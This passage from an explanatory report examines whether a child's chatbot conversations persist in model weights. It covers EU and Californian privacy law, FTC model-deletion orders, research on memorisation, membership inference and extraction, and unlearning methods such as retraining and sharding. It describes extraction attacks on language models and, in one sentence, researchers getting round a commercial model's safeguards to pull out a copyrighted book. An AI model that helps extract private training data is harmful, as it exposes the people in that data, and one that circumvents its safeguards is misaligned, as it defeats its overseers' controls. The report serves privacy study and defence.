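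If the argument from tokens were right, a text file of Hannah's chats would contain no personal data either, because it also consists of numbers that individually tell nobody anything about her. Yet everyone agrees that the file contains personal data. The regulator answers that a computer can recover a file exactly, even an encrypted one if it has the key, while no key recovers a model's training data in full. That is true, but it hardly helps Hannah if an ordinary question makes Moth repeat the few sentences she is worried about.

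The argument from effort is better, but it depends on facts that vary between models and change over time. Germany's federal data protection authority (BfDI, 2025) stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. Nolte, Finck and Meding's *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further, arguing that such models remain subject to the GDPR after training.

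#### The EDPB's test

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB rejected a single answer for all models. It considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model is anonymous only if two things are insignificantly likely:

- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether or not they meant to.

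When deciding whether a model is anonymous, a regulator has to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from it. These depend on how unusual the training records are, who has access to the model, what an attempt would cost and how the technology is developing. A model that is anonymous in 2026 could therefore stop being anonymous in 2028 if someone finds a cheaper attack, even if its weights haven't changed.

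The test is also strict, since both likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data. If Moth's owner trained a model on ten million people's chats and a stranger could extract the secrets of ten of them, the model would not be anonymous. But Hannah's right to erasure covers only data about her, and she would probably not be one of the ten. A finding that the weights contain some personal data would therefore not establish whether they contain hers.

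The EDPB suggests that companies let people report memorised data and explain how to reproduce it, so that the company can test ways to remove it. This is sensible for someone who has already seen a leak, but Hannah would have to type the first lines of her worst memories into Moth to see whether it finished them, which would give the company a new copy of those lines.

The law firm VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* treats the prompt as the means of identifying a person, so whether a model contains that person's data depends on whether anyone is likely to use that prompt in a given application. The same weights might contain Hannah's data when used in a public chatbot, where a former classmate could type her name, but not when used to sort invoices. This fits the EDPB's emphasis on context. This approach is less useful once a company has published the weights, because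 people can then use them for anything.

The EDPB's position is more convincing than Hamburg's because its test can distinguish a model that outputs chats on request from one that resists determined attempts to extract them. Hamburg's approach puts both outside the right to erasure. The two approaches may often lead to the same result for a chatbot that only its owner runs, because even on Hamburg's view Hannah could demand that the owner stop it from outputting her data. The difference matters most when the owner sells or publishes the weights.

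#### Two copyright rulings

Courts have faced a similar question about copyrighted works. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as making copies, even though the weights represented the lyrics only as probabilities. The judgment was still open to appeal.

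A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. The judge held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an "infringing copy" because they did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence that anyone could retrieve specific lyrics, while the London judge found that the model before her contained no copies. An approach based on what a person can get out of a particular model could fit both rulings.

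Neither ruling applies directly to Hannah's case. Song lyrics appear on thousands of web pages, whereas her chats may have appeared in the dataset only once, which would make memorisation less likely. Privacy law, however, protects more than exact wording. If Moth's reply to a stranger included, even in different words, the fact that Hannah's father used to smash plates, it might not infringe copyright but would still reveal personal data.

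### California's compromise

In June 2024, AB 1008, a bill to amend California's privacy law, listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks" among the formats in which personal information can exist. Business groups objected that weights are mathematical values from which nobody can retrieve information about an individual, and that companies would find deletion requests challenging or impossible to handle. The bill's author replied that a language model compresses text much as a .zip file does, so a company could sell people's information inside a model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) records both arguments and the amendment that followed. The amended bill covers "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information", and the governor signed it that September.

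Staff at California's privacy agency believed that the bill only restated existing law and that companies already had to answer requests to delete personal information in AI systems (Mahoney, 2024, *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*). The memo does not explain what a company has to do to the model's weights.

The change from "weights" to "systems" may have weakened the law. In *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, Francis, Do and Gray point out that the law does not define "system", a term that could include the interface and filters around a model. They also describe a legislative analysis that lists four ways to comply with a deletion request. A company could filter the system's inputs and outputs, leave the person's information out of the training data, fine-tune the model, or edit its parameters directly.

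Leaving Hannah's chats out of the next dataset protects her only from future models. A filter can stop the current model from revealing her information, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so the model may be able to output that information again if the company publishes the weights without the filter. The company also has to keep some record of her details to know what to block, which she may not want.

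### Reward models, distilled models and downloads

The reward model scores replies and writes no text, so it cannot reproduce Hannah's messages. Someone with access to it might still try membership inference, a test of whether a given record was in the training data. Normally only company staff have access, and the EDPB accepts that regulators may expect different levels of testing for an internal model and a public one. A removal request will therefore rarely extend to the reward model. Deleting it would also help little, because it has already influenced the chatbot's weights.

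To make a distilled model, Moth's owner might have the original chatbot write a million sample answers and train a smaller model on them. The answers would not include Hannah's chats unless the original had repeated them, so the company could search the new dataset and find nothing. Under the EDPB's test, the smaller model might be anonymous even if the original is not. A rival could also have distilled Moth through its public interface, and Moth's owner may not know that the rival's model exists.

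If the company published its weights and 40,000 people downloaded them, changing the version on its own servers would not affect those copies. The GDPR requires a company that erases data to tell each recipient of that data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The EDPB notes that this duty may apply when one company deploys a model that another has developed. Moth's owner could release a corrected version and notify the businesses it knows about, but it could not reach anonymous downloaders. The GDPR also does not apply to someone who runs a model at home for purely personal reasons.

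The EDPB also expects a business that deploys a downloaded model to check whether the developer trained it unlawfully, though the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* notes that such a check would take considerable effort. In California, a company must notify third parties to which it sold or "shared" a person's information. The state defines sharing in terms of targeted advertising, so a company that gives weights away for free may not have to notify anyone.

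### When a regulator orders a company to destroy a model

Algorithmic disgorgement is an order to destroy models or algorithms that a company built with unlawfully obtained data. It goes much further than an individual request, but only a regulator or a court can impose it.

In 2021, the FTC reached a settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. The agency alleged that the company had turned on face recognition by default for most users and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. According to the FTC, the settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos. The order's definition covers anything "developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users (Washington Legal Foundation, 2021). Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called this requirement an "important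 course correction", the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology reports. He contrasted it with earlier settlements that had let companies keep their algorithms, including one with Google over children's data.

The first such order in a COPPA case came in 2022, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim they were over 13, and that hundreds of users later changed their birth dates to show they were under 13. The companies had to delete the illegally collected data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) reports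 that they had 90 days to destroy the algorithms and had to confirm under penalty of perjury that they had done so.

#### What the Alexa order did

The 2023 case against Amazon is closer to Hannah's because it concerned children's voice recordings and requests to delete them. The Department of Justice alleged that Amazon kept the recordings indefinitely by default and sometimes failed to delete all of a user's recordings and transcripts on request. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million without admitting or denying the allegations. A judge approved the settlement that July, according to Law360's *Judge Approves $25 Million Settlement Of FTC’s Child Privacy Claims Against Amazon* (2023).

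Under the order that the FTC filed, Amazon had to:

- identify children's Alexa profiles that had been inactive for 18 months, and delete the personal information collected from those children within 90 days, unless a parent asked to keep it or the child started using the profile again
- delete a child's personal information whenever a parent asked
- delete any user's voice recordings, transcripts and location data from the Alexa app when the user asked
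- stop using deleted information to create or improve any "data product", a term that includes models.

**The order did not cover models that Amazon had already trained.** It states that the ban on later use "does not limit Defendant's use of any Data Product created prior to" the deletion. Amazon could therefore delete a child's recordings and keep the speech recogniser it had trained on them. The FTC's announcement said the order would prohibit Amazon from using the data "to train its algorithms". That is accurate for future training, but a parent could easily have thought it included existing models.

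Kurbo allegedly collected children's data without valid consent from the start, while the main complaints against Amazon were that it kept data too long and did not delete it properly. This may explain why the FTC treated their models differently, since Amazon could have trained some of its models while it was still allowed to hold the recordings. But it does not justify letting Amazon keep a model trained on recordings it should already have deleted. Both cases ended in settlements, so the difference may also reflect what each company was willing to accept.

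Under the "in whole or in part" wording, a model trained on 100 million conversations would fall within the definition even if the company had collected only one of them unlawfully. European regulators have to act proportionately. The EDPB allows them to order a company to erase part of a dataset or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model, and tells them to consider whether retraining would be enough. A regulator would be very unlikely to order the deletion of a chatbot used by millions of people because of Hannah's complaint alone, but it might if the company had knowingly trained on a million young children's chats without permission.

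### When the company has to keep the chats

The law sometimes forbids a company from deleting the messages that a young person most wants to erase. California's SB 1119 requires chatbot operators to preserve certain conversations from 1 July 2027, according to the text on GovBuddy. The duty applies if an operator has notified a parent of a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, or knows from a child's conversations that the child has died or seriously self-harmed. The operator must keep any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years. It also must not delete the child's account while such a record is associated with it.

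If a 16-year-old wrote such a message in September 2027 and the company alerted her mother, the company would have to keep the record until at least September 2030, when the girl would be 19. California's right to deletion has an exception for legal duties like this. The requirement is reasonable, since the record may be the only evidence of how a chatbot responded to a child in danger. But the law does not require the company to keep a second copy in its training dataset, so it could move the record to restricted storage and delete it everywhere else.

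A court can impose a much wider duty to keep data. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in copyright cases brought by The New York Times and others. The order covered deleted and temporary chats. If a teenager had deleted a conversation that summer, it would have disappeared from her history, but OpenAI would have kept a copy. The duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep most of what it had already saved.

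Such an order fits awkwardly with European law. Article 17's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member state law, so a New York court order does not qualify. OpenAI would have had to rely on the separate exception for data needed in legal claims, and it is doubtful that a newspaper's copyright case required keeping every chat deleted by, for example, a 15-year-old in Dublin.

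Hannah should ask for a copy of her chats before she asks the company to delete them, because she might need them as evidence too if she ever sued it over how Moth responded to her at 13.

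## What a trained model keeps of one conversation

Under the EDPB's test, whether Hannah's right to erasure covers Moth's weights depends on whether someone could extract her data from them. Training on her chats changed the weights, but the model may be unable to repeat anything she wrote. Researchers distinguish four effects of such training.

| Term | Meaning | Hannah's case |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Training on a text changes the weights, and with them the model's predictions | Moth gets very slightly better at predicting how teenagers describe quarrels |
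| Memorisation | The weights retain information specific to that text | Moth predicts Hannah's own sentences much better than it would have without them |
| Extraction | Someone makes the model output the text | A former classmate types her name and Moth describes her parents' fights |
| Membership inference | Someone tests whether a text was in the training data | Her mother finds a draft of a message and works out that Hannah sent it to Moth |

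Almost every text used in training has some influence on the model, usually a tiny one. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) distinguishes memorisation, which is a property of the model, from extraction, which concerns its outputs. A model can therefore memorise a text that nobody manages to extract.

### Comparing models with and without the chat

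The clearest way to measure memorisation is to compare models that trained on a text with models that did not. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorisation of a text x as:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

Here S is a random part of the dataset, A(S) is the model trained on it, and M is a score for how well that model predicts x, such as the share of tokens it gets right. E is the average over many such models. The formula therefore subtracts the average score on x of models trained without x from the average score of models trained with it.

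Suppose Moth's owner trains eight small models on random selections of chats, and four of the selections include Hannah's. The numbers below are invented.

| Text | Tokens right, trained with it | Tokens right, trained without it | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her account of a fight | 72%, 68%, 74%, 70% (average 71%) | 43%, 41%, 45%, 39% (average 42%) | 0.29 |
| Her question about fractions | 66%, 64%, 65%, 65% (average 65%) | 64%, 64%, 65%, 63% (average 64%) | 0.01 |

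The models predict her fractions question almost as well without training on it, because thousands of other pupils ask the same thing. They have memorised part of her account of the fight, but probably not enough for anyone to extract it. If a model has a 71% chance of getting each token right, its chance of getting ten in a row is only about 3%.

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. Unusual text, such as tables, passages in capitals and pages in several languages, had the highest memorization scores. Eighty-five percent of the news articles never scored above 0.2. Training on one document usually had almost no effect on the predictions for another unless the two were nearly identical. The models were small and went through their data 60 times, so the exact scores don't apply to a commercial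 chatbot.

### What makes a model memorise more

#### Repetition

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on data containing 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between one and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before a contact detail and checked whether it produced the detail. Gemma-2-2B produced 88% of the details that appeared ten times and LLaMA-3.2-1B produced 64%, while Gemma-3-1B produced almost none. For details that appeared 50 times, Gemma-3-1B produced 62%.

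The number of copies varied from detail to detail, so the researchers also tested Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 details at each number of copies. The model produced none of them after one copy, 36% after five and 90% after ten. A chatbot might leak less, because the researchers had trained these models specifically to find and fill in private details.

A homework question that Hannah asks once is therefore a much smaller risk than a confession she makes in 20 chats. She would probably word the confession differently each time, but *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites earlier research that found near-copies can also cause memorisation.

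Repetition can also make the formula understate memorisation. Among articles with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found that memorisation scores fell as the number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39), because models trained without one copy had usually seen another. If Hannah makes the same confession in 20 chats, a model might get 90% of it right after training on all 20, 89% after training on 19 and 42% after training on none. The formula gives 0.48 for all 20 chats together but only 0.01 for one, because removing one chat changes very little. To measure what a model keeps from a child's chats, a company should therefore treat her whole account as one example.

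Developers can also repeat a child's words without meaning to. If they turn a conversation with 12 replies into 12 training examples, each with all the earlier messages, the child's first message appears in every one. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies this kind of repetition as a cause of memorisation in bots that handle tasks such as restaurant bookings. The researchers extracted the records that the bots make of a user's requests. When they used no hints, at best 67% of the individual details they extracted, and 26% of the complete records, matched the training data.

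#### Whether the model learns to produce the child's words

A developer can fine-tune a model to predict only the chatbot's replies, with the user's messages as context. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) found that names could leak even when they appeared only in the input. The study of booking bots, by contrast, assumes that a model trained this way does not memorise the user's messages.

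Szep and colleagues fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital reports to write follow-up plans, then prompted them with the text before a patient's name, plus the name's first letter. They counted every output that matched any name in the reports. For Llama 3.2 3B, the count rose from 9,112 before fine-tuning to 13,920 after. The model had not yet trained on the reports when it produced the first 9,112 matches, so many matches were probably common names. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the count fell slightly after fine-tuning.

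A name's frequency explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the researchers extracted it. They suspect that the name's context and usefulness for the task matter more. A child's confession is central to the conversation, and the chatbot will often repeat it in a sympathetic reply. When it does, training only on the chatbot's replies would still teach the model to produce her secret.

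#### Model size

A larger model can store more. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports that small models trained on random data stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight). Random data contains no patterns to learn, so anything the models retained had to be memorised.

If that figure holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters could store 28.8 billion bits. Spread evenly over 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token. If Hannah wrote 5,000 tokens, the model would keep about ten bits of information from them, just enough to pick one item out of 1,000. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a different set-up. At that rate, the model would keep about two bits from Hannah's tokens.

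But models memorise some texts more than others. The same 28.8 billion bits amount to 3.6 gigabytes, enough to hold many secrets if the model keeps almost nothing of most texts. The average therefore suggests that a model keeps little of a typical chat, but it could keep much more of an unusual one.

#### Unusual content

In an experiment on mostly English text, Morris and colleagues found that models typically memorised texts with the rarest words most. Of the 20 most memorised passages, 17 contained other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. One model could reproduce an entire Japanese passage from its first token, even though the researchers had removed duplicates.

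By the same logic, a girl with a very rare surname is probably at greater risk than one called Emily Jones, and so is a boy who switches between English and his grandmother's language. "I feel sick every morning" is private, but so many people write it that a model can predict it without having memorized any one person's message. The risk is greatest when a child writes a common secret next to a rare name, because the name can identify the child and a stranger can type it into the model to try to draw out the secret.

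#### Late and repeated training

A model is more likely to retain signs of a text it trained on recently or several times. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 models to study this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). For each experiment, they trained 128 reference models on random halves of a dataset. They compared how well a text was predicted by the reference models that had trained on it and by those that hadn't, then checked which group the target model resembled.

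The test's score is the chance that it ranks a text from the training data above one from outside, so 50% is no better than guessing. The score was 62% for a model that went through its whole dataset once, and 74% for the same kind of model that went through half the data twice. For a larger model, the score rose from 57% after one pass to 80% after ten. Within a single pass, texts the model saw later and longer texts tended to be easier to detect.

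A child's chat is probably more exposed in fine-tuning than among the trillions of tokens of pretraining data, because fine-tuning comes late in training and often goes through the data more than once.

### Proving that a chat was in the training data

Even this strong test performed fairly poorly under ordinary conditions. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, it never reached 70% on models trained on a single pass through a suitably large dataset. Of the 1,000 texts that the test most confidently placed in the training data, 713 were there, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. Morris and colleagues predict that a simpler test, based only on how well a model predicts a text, would do no better than chance on the average text in most modern models' training data.

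Hannah could not run the stronger test on Moth because she would need something like its training data and the money to train many models. Even if someone ran it for her and it did not detect her chats, Moth's owner might still have trained on them. The company's own records, if it kept them, would be much better evidence.

A successful test also does not mean the text is at risk of extraction. None of the 713 texts was practical to extract. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Noor and colleagues similarly found that one membership score did little better than chance at predicting which contact details a model would reveal.

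### Getting the words out

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that extracting training data from a language model was a practical risk. They generated many texts with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked out 1,800 that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 of them came from the training data. Some contained people's names and contact details. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) showed that training ChatGPT to behave as a helpful assistant had not prevented extraction.

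The strongest recent results from deployed chatbots concern books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in 2025. They extracted 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting round its safeguards. They extracted 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without doing so. GPT-4.1 yielded only 4%. Most of their experiments, on 11 books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less. Many websites quote a famous book, so these figures are a poor guide to how much of a child's chats a model could reproduce. But they do show that a chatbot's refusal to repeat a text does not prove that the model cannot produce it.

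Fine-tuning data are a closer comparison. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that open models readily repeat examples from the later stages of training. Standard string matching missed most of these repeats because their wording or numbers differed trivially from the originals. The paper compared meanings instead and estimated that string matching had undercounted the repeats at least tenfold.

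Comparing meanings is also a better test of privacy, because a paraphrase can still reveal Hannah's secret. But a match in meaning is weaker evidence that a model memorised a particular child's conversation, because many teenagers describe similar troubles.

### When a test finds nothing

A company that tries and fails to extract Hannah's chats from Moth cannot safely conclude that Moth has not kept them, partly because chatbots choose their words with some randomness. If each attempt had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one of her messages, a company that made 1,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of never seeing it. But the message would appear about ten times in a million similar attempts by users.

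The test may also use the wrong prompt. A model might fail to continue Hannah's sentence but still correctly answer a question about her family. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* cites evidence that word-for-word memorisation does not necessarily predict whether ordinary questions can extract the information.

Later training can also make information recoverable again. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had learned which email address belonged to which person and then become worse at recalling it. In one comparison, further fine-tuning without any real records raised the share of correct addresses from 42% to 63%. The same change produced no gain in a matched model that had never seen the addresses, so better guessing alone does not explain the increase. The effect was much weaker when names and answers were paired at random,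 and a child's secret may be more like a random pairing than like a work email address built from a name. Still, if Moth's owner publishes the weights, a test of today's model cannot show what people could recover after modifying it.

### When a model completes text it never saw

A model can sometimes complete a passage that was not in its training data, so a match does not prove that the model memorized that passage. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models and found 50-token passages that the models could finish word for word from the first half. They deleted those passages from the dataset and trained new models from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. Some passages had near-copies elsewhere in the data, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model could continue.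 When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they call it extraction. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported that models could reproduce up to 90% of some books. Cooper criticises it for counting runs of only five words, for using prompts that may have given away some of the text, and for lacking control experiments to show how many matches would occur by chance. Cooper accepts that the longest passages in the paper are genuine.

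The 37-word standard works for novels but not for children's secrets, which can be very short. *MinorBench* (2025), a study of chatbot risks to children, examined real logs from school chatbots and found the eight-word message "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" A model that produced those words might have memorised the child's message or composed a sentence that many unhappy children could write.

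A control can help separate the two. If Moth answers that Hannah's father was violent, a tester could ask the same question about 100 girls with invented names. If Moth gives the same answer for 60 of them, its answer about Hannah is probably a guess. The answer would still be upsetting for a classmate to read, and because it happens to be true, the classmate could not tell it was a guess.

### What companies have not published

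The experiments above mostly used web pages, books, hospital reports or planted contact details. Developers' release reports sometimes include extraction tests on general training data, but the major companies have not published such tests on their users' conversations. Outsiders do not know how many times each company trains on a chat, whether it trains models to predict the user's words, or how well it removes repeated messages. Any of these could change the risk considerably.

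Public collections of chats fill only part of the gap. *WildChat* (2024) contains more than a million conversations from people who received free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their data. Its creators removed personal details automatically and showed that the chats were useful for fine-tuning other chatbots. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that later studies still found sensitive information in the data. The service required no account, so nobody knows how many of its users were minors. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) reports that the creators have removed some users' data at their request. These removals do not change models that others had already trained on the earlier version.

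No published study appears to have measured how much of the minors' chats in WildChat a model memorises. Researchers could at least measure this for users in general by fine-tuning small models with and without one person's conversations. They would have to group the chats by scrambled internet address, a method that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) treats with caution because several people can share a connection.

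A company could learn more about what Moth kept of Hannah's chats, because it has her log and its own older models. Suppose Moth correctly predicts 9 percentage points more of the tokens in her log than the last version made before she used it. Some of that gain would come from Moth being a better model. If Moth also did 7 points better on similar chats that volunteers had written and the company had never trained on, only about 2 points would suggest memorisation. The company would have to run this test before it deleted her log.

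## Removal by retraining, and limits set in advance

If Moth's owner found signs that its model had memorised part of Hannah's log, the surest remedy would be to train the model again without her chats. Researchers call this kind of removal exact unlearning. To define it, let D be everyone else's data, h Hannah's chats, A the training procedure and U the removal procedure. Removal is exact if, for every set W of possible models:

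P[U(A(D ∪ h), h) ∈ W] = P[A(D) ∈ W]

The left side is the chance of getting a model in W by training on everything and then removing Hannah's chats. The right side is the chance of getting one by training without her chats. The definition compares probabilities because training starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on the same data produce different models.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, point out that two models trained on different data could have the same weights. So nobody can prove that Hannah's chats are gone by inspecting Moth's weights, and the proof has to come from what the company did.

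Exact unlearning removes records, which does not always remove the facts in them. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a fact may come from records that nobody has identified. If a friend of Hannah's also told Moth about the smashed plates, a model retrained without Hannah's chats might still reveal the incident.

### Training again from the start

Full retraining meets the definition automatically, but it costs the same whether the company removes one user's data or a million users' data. Suppose Moth's training took 60 days and cost $50 million. If 30 people asked for removal on different days and the company retrained each time, it would spend $1.5 billion.

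Retraining costs much less if the company used the chats only for fine-tuning. It can go back to the pretrained model, which was not trained on them, and repeat the later stages. If those stages made up 2% of the training cost, repeating them would cost $1 million. The company would also have to retrain any reward model trained on Hannah's chats, or their influence would pass into the new chatbot.

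Companies regularly replace their models anyway, so removing data at the next retraining costs almost nothing extra. If Moth's owner trains a new version from scratch every six months, it can leave out the data of everyone who has asked for removal since the last one, then retire the old version. But Hannah may have to wait longer than the law allows, since the GDPR normally gives a company one month to act, or three for complex requests. The removal also fails if the new version starts from the old weights or trains on the old model's answers.

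Exact methods are often regarded as the "gold standard" of unlearning, according to *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025), but they can help reveal what a company deleted. Someone who kept the old version of the model could look for passages that it predicts much better than the new version does, and some of those would probably come from the deleted chats.

A company that saved copies of the model during training can avoid retraining from the beginning. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that records which examples the training program uses at each step, along with the random seeds and other settings. To remove an example, the system returns to the last copy saved before the example's first use, then repeats the rest of the run with a blank in the example's place. The largest test removed a random 5% of the examples from a run with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Every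 parameter of the resulting model exactly matched that of a separate run that had also used blanks.

The saving is usually small, however. Removing one randomly placed example means repeating half the run on average, and removing m examples means repeating about m/(m + 1) of it. If Hannah had 20 chats scattered through the data, her request alone would require repeating about 95% of the run. In the large test, the replay took 3,136 seconds and the original run took 3,183.

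A company could reduce the retraining needed for removal by putting children's chats near the end of training. In a test on a smaller model, Abdullah X removed examples from late in the training run by repeating only the last 41% of it. But Hayes and colleagues found that texts a model saw later tended to be easier to detect, so this order would probably leave more to remove. The method does not work on a model whose owner did not keep the necessary records from the start.

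### Splitting the data into shards

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. If Moth had 10 million users and its owner chose 20 shards, it would work like this:

1. The company divides the users into 20 shards of 500,000.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange nothing.
3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice.
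4. When someone uses Moth, all 20 models make a prediction and the software combines them, by a vote or an average.

When Hannah asks for removal, the company finds her shard, goes back to the copy of that shard's model saved before her slice was used, and retrains from there. The other 19 models never used her chats. Retraining one shard takes about a twentieth of the work of full retraining, and slicing cuts that by up to a third on average.

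The advantage shrinks quickly as removal requests arrive. With 20 shards, a randomly placed request misses any given shard with probability 19/20, so 50 requests all miss it with probability (19/20)^50, or about 8%. In general, with S shards and K requests, the expected share of shards affected is 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K.

| Requests | Share of 20 shards touched | Average number of shards |
|---|---|---|
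| 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 10 | 40% | 8 |
| 20 | 64% | 13 |
| 50 | 92% | 18 to 19 |
| 100 | 99% | Nearly all 20 |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that the method stops saving time once there are about three times as many requests as shards, or 60 here. They expected far fewer, about one request per million records, based on Google's experience with the right to be forgotten. That would be about ten requests for Moth. But people may be more eager to erase what they told a chatbot at 13. If one user in 1,000 asked, the company would face 10,000 requests and have to retrain every shard.

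Handling requests in batches reduces retraining. If the company handled 50 requests one at a time, it would retrain a shard 50 times, which is as much work as 2.5 full trainings. If it collected them for a month and handled them together, it would retrain each affected shard once, which is about 0.92 of a full training.

Keeping each user's chats in one shard also helps. If the company scattered Hannah's 20 chats at random, they would land in about 13 of the 20 shards, and removing them would mean retraining most of the model. Software can prevent this by calculating the shard from the account number, so that all her chats go to the same one.

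The company could also put data from the users most likely to ask for removal in a few shards. Bourtoule and colleagues tested this with three imaginary countries whose residents differed in how likely they were to ask. The grouping reduced the expected retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. They warn that such grouping could make a model less fair. If Moth's owner put all the minors' conversations in two shards, only two of the 20 models would be trained on them, and the other 18 might outvote those two. The company would also have to know which users were minors.

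According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee holds provided people's deletion requests do not depend on the models the company has published. Hannah might ask for deletion because a classmate saw Moth repeat her words. Retraining would still take her chats out of the shard, but the two sides of the equation might no longer be exactly equal. The paper shows that choosing the shards independently of one another can restore a guarantee.

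#### Why sharding suits language models badly

Bourtoule and colleagues tested the method with 20 shards on two simple tasks. Removing data was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for predicting purchases and 2.45 times faster for reading house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of labelled photographs, the method was only 1.36 times faster. The correct label was among the top five predictions about 19 percentage points less often, because each model had too few examples of each kind of object.

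Language models probably resemble the harder case. If a developer divided 15 trillion tokens among 20 models, each would train on 750 billion. Each would have to learn grammar and arithmetic separately, and a subject that appears in only a few documents might reach only one or two of them. The developer would also have to run all 20 models to answer each message. Using more shards reduces the computation needed for each deletion, but *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, points out that it also means more models to train and maintain.

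A better plan is to pretrain one model without any chats and shard only the fine-tuning. Bourtoule and colleagues tested something similar with images, starting from a model already trained on other photographs and using ten shards for the later training. This cut the loss in top-five accuracy to under one point. For Moth, each shard could train an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the shared model. Removal would then be exact for the chats, as long as none of them were in the pretraining data.

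### Parts that a company can detach

A company can also train part of a model on particular data and later remove that part. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) started with a model trained on public text. For each of seven other datasets, such as news or Reddit posts, they copied some of the model's layers and trained only the copy, called an expert, on that dataset. A component called a router chooses which experts process each token. Since each dataset affects only its own expert and that expert's entry in the router, deleting both leaves a model that was never trained on that dataset.

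When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but performed about as well as before on unrelated tasks. The design lowers quality somewhat. In a test with experts for maths, code and educational text, the model averaged 47.8 points across a range of benchmarks. A model trained on the same data combined, with about twice the computing, averaged 51.5, and the public model alone averaged 36.9.

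Moth's owner could put all minors' chats in one expert. If a court ruled that the company should never have used those chats, the company could detach the expert the same day and keep the rest of Moth. Removing only Hannah's chats would still mean retraining the expert on the other children's chats. That takes much less compute than retraining all of Moth, because Shi and colleagues trained each expert on 50 billion tokens and the public model on a trillion. The company could not give every child a separate expert, since Hannah's 5,000 tokens are far too few to train one.

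An expert can leak its training data while it is attached to the model. Shi and colleagues prompted their model with the openings of 10,000 maths documents and extracted 0.7% of the documents. They extracted 0.1% from the public model, which had not been trained on them. Shi and colleagues recommend adding differential privacy if the data are sensitive.

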